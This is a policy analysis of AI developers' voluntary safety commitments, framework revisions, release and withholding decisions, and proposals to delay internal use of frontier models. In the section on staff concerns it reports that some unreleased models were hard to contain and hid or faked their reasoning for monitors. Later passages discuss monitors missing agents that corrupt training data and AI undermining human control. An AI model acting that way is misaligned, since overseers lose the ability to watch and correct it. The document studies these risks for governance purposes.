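In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a rubric based on the eight promises to score the 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

The study scored what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. The rubric also covered companies such as Adobe, for which a promise about frontier models matters less. But the low scores show that the public could not check whether most companies had kept the promise about unreleased models.

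The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has a broader scope. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D-. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

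The institute campaigns against superintelligence and chose the indicators, so critics can fairly ask whether another organisation would have weighted them differently. The index is also a poor measure of compliance, because a company can lose marks for lacking a plan it never promised, and can get a bad grade even if it fully keeps a weak promise.

### One change at each company

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that over the past two years all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises. ARI gives no examples there, but the companies' own documents do.

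| | Earlier version | Later version | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025: it would not "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | 2026: it recommends strict standards for the industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | If one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace |
| OpenAI | 2023: persuasion was one of four risks with thresholds | 2025: persuasion is no longer in the framework | It needs solutions across society and doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm |
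| Google DeepMind | 2024: if precautions weren't ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols | 2026: it lists conditions for acceptable risk, without that sentence | It can't always anticipate which precautions future models will need |

Anthropic's change to its safety policy is the clearest retreat. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the first version, in 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate precautions in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that wording, but *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces it with public goals, which are "not hard commitments", and regular reports on risk. The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control, since that promise made no exception for cases where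 rivals are careless.

OpenAI made a narrower change when it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and political manipulation could do great harm without reaching either threshold. The company now deals with manipulation mainly through rules for how its models behave and how customers may use them, so a duty that once applied to the model now applies mostly to products.

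The case against Google is the weakest. Google's 2024 wording already allowed an alternative to stopping, and the 2026 version also tightened some rules. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, praises the framework's stronger security standard and new lower thresholds, but criticises its reliance on internal judgement. So ARI is right about Anthropic and partly right about OpenAI, but this change is not enough evidence for its claim about Google.

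### OpenAI's Critical threshold in practice

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its promise to halt development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI described stricter controls and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework's word was "halt".

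OpenAI could reply that the framework required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, that it did so on 7 August, and that it stopped whatever fell short of them. A critic could reply that a list of measures in an announcement is not a standard. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

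OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In 25 days, OpenAI had gone from having no published Critical standard to deciding that it had met one. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, and other safeguards could catch some of the rest. The framework doesn't say what percentage is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the 2025 version for setting no level of assurance, and said it therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

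OpenAI did give up time and computing power for safety, however. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI might have done much of this in response to the attack on Hugging Face even without a framework, but it treated Astra differently from earlier models because of the threshold.

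The framework also depends on the people who apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### When a competitor moves first

All three companies allow for competitors with weaker precautions, but in different ways.

OpenAI may relax a safeguard if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the safeguard would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

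Google's safety commitments allow it to consider how capable and well protected other public models are when it judges whether a release adds much risk. They also allow it to treat its security as adequate if it matches that of similar models elsewhere. These clauses don't require Google to announce that it has relied on a competitor's weak safeguards.

The argument for such clauses is that criminals will use the weaker model anyway. Suppose Halden's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to use Larch for an attack, and a rival's equally capable model stops 40%. If Halden then relaxed its safeguards to 60%, an attacker who tried each model once would fail with both

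- 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of the time before the change;
- 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of the time after it.

The attacker's chance of success would therefore rise from 62% to 76%, if the two attempts are independent. Halden's safeguards are less useful when a rival is careless, but they still help. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out this change, if OpenAI applies it honestly.

Two companies that both follow OpenAI's rule can't keep undercutting each other, but a third company with no framework could still lower the minimum for both.

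Anthropic instead specifies when it will delay a model. Its clauses apply to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic promises to delay such a model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither condition holds in a close race with even one careless rival, when the public might most want a firm promise. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

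### Learning, or giving in to competition

Anthropic (2026) presented the 2026 rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. Some of its revisions fit that description well. It originally planned full assessments every three months, but changed the interval to six months after finding that the shorter one made teams test often instead of thoroughly. In April 2026 it made the policy stricter by giving the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

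Other changes look less innocent. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its next security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a model for the first time. It argued that few employees could steal the weights and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. That may be correct, but a company has an obvious motive to conclude that a requirement is unnecessary just before it takes effect.

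A change in July 2026 is harder to classify. One sign that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research is that AI progress doubles its usual pace. If models normally become 9 times as good a year, measured by the computing power they would otherwise need, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools dramatically speed up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. It reasoned that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration. The clarification makes sense, but it also means AI could do much more of the research without triggering the precautions.

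For Anthropic's largest change, the two explanations are nearly the same. The company concluded that competition could make a unilateral pause harmful, and withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. It acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic has since promised to wait 14 days regardless of what rivals do, so competition has not ended unilateral promises, but that is much shorter than an open-ended pause.

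OpenAI is moving toward stricter commitments on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI adopts this as a firm rule, it will be making a stricter promise about unreleased models than it did in 2025.

Overall, AI developers have kept their promises to test and report better than their promises to stop. One would expect this if competition matters, because a report hurts a company's competitive position much less than months of delay would.

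### Could a broken promise count as deception?

The FTC, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. That could include a false statement about how Halden tests or guards its unreleased models.

A promise about the future is harder to enforce, because Halden may have meant it at the time. If Halden announces a new policy before acting on it, customers can no longer say that the old one misled them about what Halden did afterward. But the FTC has objected to some policy changes. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then rented it out and rewrote its privacy policy. The FTC considered it unfair to apply the new policy to information that customers had given under the old one. Halden's customers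 could make a similar argument if they had paid in advance because of its safety promises, but the hospital could not.

It is also difficult to prove that a company broke goals it described as "not hard commitments". Anthropic keeps separate documents for complying with laws such as SB 53, so breaking its main policy does not necessarily break the law. Now that its shares are public, investors might sue over false statements about safety, but they would be seeking compensation for their own losses. A successful deception case usually leads to an order to stop misleading people rather than to stop training a model.

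### A record of kept and broken promises

Outsiders could judge voluntary safety commitments much better if developers published a record each time a model approached a threshold. Each record would list the rule in force when testing began, the precautions already in place, the length of any delay and who approved the next step. If the company changed the rule before proceeding, the record would include both versions.

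Suppose Halden's framework calls for a delay ten times in two years. If Halden waits eight times and loosens the rule twice after publishing new evidence, it has mostly kept its word and has changed the rule because of what it learned. But if it waits only twice and loosens the rule the other eight times, usually just after a rival's release, competition better explains the changes.

Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its policy and plans to commission an outside compliance review about once a year. But the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were safe. The reviewers would also need to know where the company stood relative to its rivals each time it decided whether to wait, because waiting is much easier for a company with a large lead.

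## Whether to release, restrict or withhold a model

A duty to protect the public can give a developer reasons both to release a model and to withhold it. Suppose Larch's successor can find security holes that no human expert has noticed. If Halden sells it to everyone, criminals may use it against hospitals. But if Halden withholds it, hospitals can't use it to find the holes first, and a rival's model may give criminals the same ability a few months later.

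### Who gains and who bears the risk

Halden has more choices than release or secrecy:

| Option | Who gains | Who bears the risk | Who can see what the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Anyone with enough computing power, including rivals | Everyone, permanently | Anyone can study the model, but nobody can watch how strangers use it |
| General release without special filters | Customers and Halden | Victims of misuse, and customers who rely on bad answers | Halden, users, researchers and journalists |
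| General release with safeguards | The same people, except those whose legitimate work the filters block | The same people, mainly when someone gets around the filters | The same people |
| Access for selected partners | The partners, the people they protect, and Halden | Outsiders, if a partner is careless or malicious | Halden and the partners |
| Internal use only | Halden, and outsiders if it shares the results | Everyone, if the model escapes or Halden abuses it | Halden, and any evaluators or officials it informs |
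| No use at all | Possibly Halden's rivals | People the model would have helped, and everyone if a thief takes the stored weights | Nobody |

Limiting who can use a model reduces the number of people who could use it for crime, but also the number who might notice a problem. The options lower in the table are not always safer than those above them. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning think developers often run models internally without safeguards.

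### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages in 2019. In February it published a small version and held back the largest because it worried that people would mass-produce fake news and spam. It published bigger versions in May and August, and the largest in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage, so its release is poor evidence of how well a staged release would work for a dangerous model. But each stage gave OpenAI a chance to learn something before the next.

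In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The organisations were to use the model to secure their software under Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic was therefore right that the model could help attackers, but the benefit to defenders was less certain because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

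The head start lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release with filters, although the government soon forced the company to withdraw it temporarily. By September the filters on the next version, Fable 5.1, let any customer look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic acknowledged that they still blocked some harmless work. Three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test that Anthropic reported. By then the company was relying on filters to limit how the public used this ability, rather than withholding the ability itself. Anthropic had found no critical way around the filters, but attackers may search for longer than its testers did.

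A restricted release also requires the developer to choose whom to protect. A small clinic that isn't among Halden's twenty partners can still benefit if a partner fixes software that the clinic uses. But the clinic has to install the fix, and if that takes four months, a two-month head start won't be enough.

### Models that staff don't want to release

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some of these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders expected to find a solution, while others thought the companies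 should stop training new models.

Many people have made these serious claims, but they haven't provided test results, and outsiders can't tell how often the models behaved this way. The details matter because some people propose keeping frontier models inside the companies. That would stop customers from misusing them, but it would do little about a model that escapes from internal tests, and it might make that problem worse if engineers then felt free to drop the filters.

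Outsiders can benefit from a model they can't use. Mills says an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it. Halden could similarly withhold its model and publish a new drug candidate or a software fix. But Halden would choose the questions, and a disease that interested nobody at the company might wait a long time.

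### Withholding a discovery

Some of a model's results may be too dangerous to publish. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

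Secrecy gives everyone who relies on the affected algorithms time to replace them, but it also prevents a hospital's IT manager from knowing whether the hospital uses any of them. That may not matter much, because the remedy is to adopt the newer standards either way, but a manager with a limited budget would like to know which systems to replace first. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so the public doesn't have to rely on the companies' word.

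The findings may not stay secret, because two companies made discoveries of this kind separately and a third could too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. A customer might also get the same results by asking a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Without such safeguards, releasing the models could make the secret findings available anyway.

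### Ninety days of public use

Three days before that statement, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that developers were keeping too much to themselves. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, makes roughly this argument:

1. If a model is too risky for the public to use, it is riskier still to let it build its successor, which will be able to do everything the model can do and more.
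2. The problems a developer must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with that work.
3. Public use helps developers improve alignment, and it alerts the public and governments to what is coming.
4. Left to their incentives, developers will release models that are further and further behind the ones they use themselves.

No developer should use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

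Patel draws a comparison with someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park, so they leave it at home with the baby. The proposal amends Amodei's waiting period and would apply to the whole industry. It would not force Halden to release every model, or any model before its filters were ready. The public version could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for that. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research as long as Fable had been on sale.

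A week earlier, Brinton proposed in *If it's not safe for the public* that developers use only publicly released models for internal research and development. This rule has no 90-day wait, but taken literally it is stricter than Patel's about which version of a model developers may use. Halden's engineers would have to use the version customers get, filters included.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a rule that doesn't involve the public at all. A developer would file a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. It could then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90.

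Suppose again that Halden finishes Larch's successor on 1 March 2028, and that it files the hash that day but needs until 1 June to prepare a public release. Under each rule, the model could start helping with AI research on these dates:

| Rule | Earliest date | If Halden never releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| annawang's testing period | 11 March to 30 May | Same date |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14 days | 15 March | Same date |
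| Amodei's proposed law | 30 April to 30 May | Same date |
| Brinton's rule | 1 June | Never |
| Patel's rule | 30 August | Never |

Patel and Brinton would thus end internal-only use for AI research. Under Patel's rule, Halden could still use an unreleased model to prove theorems.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Brinton estimates the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models from a chart by METR. The chart uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. From late February to late September 2026, the best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public one, or 5.4 points allowing for the weeks when Fable was off the market.

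The scores in METR's report make this plausible. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), the report's appendix gives 178.6 for an unreleased model called Model 4, 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1. At the end of September the gap was therefore

178.6 − 174.5 = 4.1 points,

and it would have been 6.1 if Anthropic had not released Opus 5.5 that month.

This check is not independent, because all the scores came from Anthropic. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models for this assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

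Five points is hard to picture. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score on its own index had been rising by about 14 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic's lead over its own customers was worth

5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months.

If Anthropic was improving twice as fast as that, the lead was about two months. The dates of one release fit this shorter figure better. METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later.

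By another measure, public and internal models may differ more in reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises METR's findings for several companies in February and March 2026. At 80% reliability, the best public models could complete tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, and METR thought the best internal models could probably complete tasks that take 3 to 4 hours.

Patel expects the gap to grow, partly because the same delay amounts to more points when scores rise faster. A three-month delay amounts to 3.5 points if scores rise by 14 points a year, but 7 points if they rise by 28. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic's rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled since October 2025, although Brinsa reports that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them.

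The other reason is that release may stop being worth the trouble. It takes filters, legal work and training the model in things like slide design, none of which helps a company build its next model. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage of the essay that cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, about a third of all use of Claude was Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. If that is right, customers are becoming less important to the company, at least in their share of its computer use.

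So far, however, the scores don't show a growing gap. The gap was 4.1 points at the end of September, slightly below the average for the previous seven months. Patel's forecast could still be right, but it is based more on incentives than on past scores.

Releasing models would not close every gap either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies apply about 10,000 times more computing power to their models than ordinary users can. Even if Halden and the hospital had the same model, Halden could run far more copies of it.

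### Different dangers inside and outside the company

A model can be dangerous because it obeys the wrong person or because it obeys nobody. The difference matters for premise 1. With invented numbers, suppose that one person in a million would use Larch's successor to make a weapon, that it has 100 million users, and that its filters stop 95% of these attempts. The number who get through is

100,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.05 = 5 people.

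Halden has 2,000 employees. Even with no filters at all, the expected number of would-be attackers among them is

2,000 × 0.000001 = 0.002.

Halden could reasonably decide that the model was too risky for the public but acceptable for its staff. Premise 1 would then be false, provided the model did what the staff asked.

Patel answers that the developer relies on the same monitoring for customers and for internal use. If Halden's monitors can't catch the model helping a customer with a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents corrupting the training data for the next model. This is a good reply where the monitors are the weak point. It works less well where the problem is the number of strangers using the model, because the developer can also keep criminals away by limiting access.

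Whether a developer should use an unreleased model internally depends partly on why it thinks the model is unfit for release. Mills' sources mentioned models that hid their reasoning and were hard to contain. Those are also reasons to keep a model away from AI research, and they support Patel's position. If the only worry were that a customer might talk the model into giving forbidden advice, internal use would be easier to defend.

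The reverse case is a model that does no harm in public but would be dangerous in the research lab. AdamYedidia, who mostly agrees with Patel, doubts that a trouble-free public period would show that a model is safe for building its successor. Patel's exemption strengthens this doubt, because if the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, 90 days of public use will produce no evidence about how the model behaves when it does. Customers also rarely give a model permission to launch training runs. They would probably find many faults that Halden's testers had missed, but not necessarily the ones that matter most for the next model.

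Testing inside the company could find some of these faults. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear when many agents work together or during long tasks, and would therefore test these models for longer. Developers could also combine testing with public use, but this would lengthen the delay.

### What release gives to attackers and rivals

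Every release gives attackers something new to try. Patel replies that developers may take as long as they need to build filters first. But his rule would give them a reason to hurry. If Halden can't use its best model for research until 90 days after release, each week spent improving the filters delays that research by a week. A regulator would have to check that the filters were good enough before the 90 days began. It would also have to define "public", or Halden could start the 90 days by offering the model to anyone willing to pay $1 million a month.

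Releasing a model also helps rivals. Patel would allow the public version to refuse to do AI research, but a competitor can learn from a model without asking it about AI. In distillation, a company trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, according to *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026). A stronger public model would provide better answers to train on. Brinton nevertheless thinks a rule about released models would let the United States keep its lead over China without hurting developers' revenue much.

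It is hard to predict whether releasing a model speeds up the race. A release shows competitors what is possible, which may make them hurry. Patel thinks the rule would reduce race dynamics. At the least, a developer would gain less from racing ahead in secret, since it couldn't use the result for research until everyone had seen it.

### Keeping the best models inside a few companies

Patel also wants to prevent an extreme concentration of power in the leading company, such as the secret power grab that Stix and colleagues imagine. Even if the company behaved well, doctors and scientists elsewhere would get the benefits late. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated.

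Developers can solve part of this problem by publishing information about a model without releasing it. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. METR's report made that much harder to believe by including unreleased models' scores, and the public learned this while Model 4 stayed inside Anthropic. But a report doesn't help a scientist who needs to use the model, and it doesn't weaken the company that has it.

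Ordinary release has limits too, because the developer still decides who can use the model and at what price. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, but not those of internal models. On its own, this rule might work against Patel's aim, since a company could avoid giving away its best model by not releasing it. Combined with Patel's rule, it would make Halden publish a model's weights before using that model to build the next one, so nobody would need to steal them.

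### Weights can't be recalled

If customers reach Larch through Halden's servers, Halden can improve the filters, ban an account or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for copies of the weights on other people's computers, and users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards.

Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that later improvements may not undo the spread of dangerous abilities. By 2035, people may easily get around safeguards that hold today, and advice on making a biological weapon will be just as deadly. This is a strong argument for caution about publishing weights. Unless someone publishes an equivalent, it applies less to a model on a company's servers, because the company can retire it.

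Publishing dangerous weights is therefore a worse mistake than delaying the release of harmless ones. If Halden waits six months to publish weights that turn out to be harmless, the public loses six months of benefits, but if it immediately publishes weights that turn out to be dangerous, the danger remains for as long as anyone keeps a copy. When Halden is unsure whether the weights are dangerous, it should usually offer the model through its own servers first.

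That doesn't mean it should never publish weights. Iaso quotes Anthropic as saying that it has never advocated a ban on open models and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Iaso thinks requiring these tests amounts to a ban. Whether it does depends largely on the test. No open model will pass a test that requires safeguards nobody can remove, but many might pass one that measures how much the model adds to what attackers can already do.

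### Measurements that would decide

Developers and regulators could settle more of these disputes with evidence than they do now. For Larch's successor, the most useful measurements would be:

- **What it adds for attackers.** Testers could compare how far novices get with the model and with the tools they already have. If the difference is small, withholding the model protects nobody.
- **How often the filters fail.** This includes dangerous requests that get through and legitimate ones that don't.
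- **How fast defenders are.** A restricted release should last until partners have fixed the worst flaws and most people have installed the fixes.
- **How soon others will catch up.** If a rival will publish an equal model in two months, Halden can only buy two months.
- **How well Halden controls its own agents.** Testers could plant bad behaviour and count how much of it the monitors miss. A high number would rule out using the model to build its successor, even if customers could safely use it.

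The last of these is the hardest to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it.

Outside evaluators also have little time. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 some of its hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to show the model's limits.

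A precise measurement can mislead the public if the developer chooses how to describe it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR, using the private version of the same document, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

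Anthropic and OpenAI could test Patel's proposal with data they probably have. For each model released in 2026, they could list the serious faults that users found in the first 90 days, then count those that their own staff had missed and that also affected the model's work inside the company. If there were many, 90 days of public use would justify losing a lot of research time. If users mostly found new ways to get forbidden advice, a longer period of internal testing would be the better rule.
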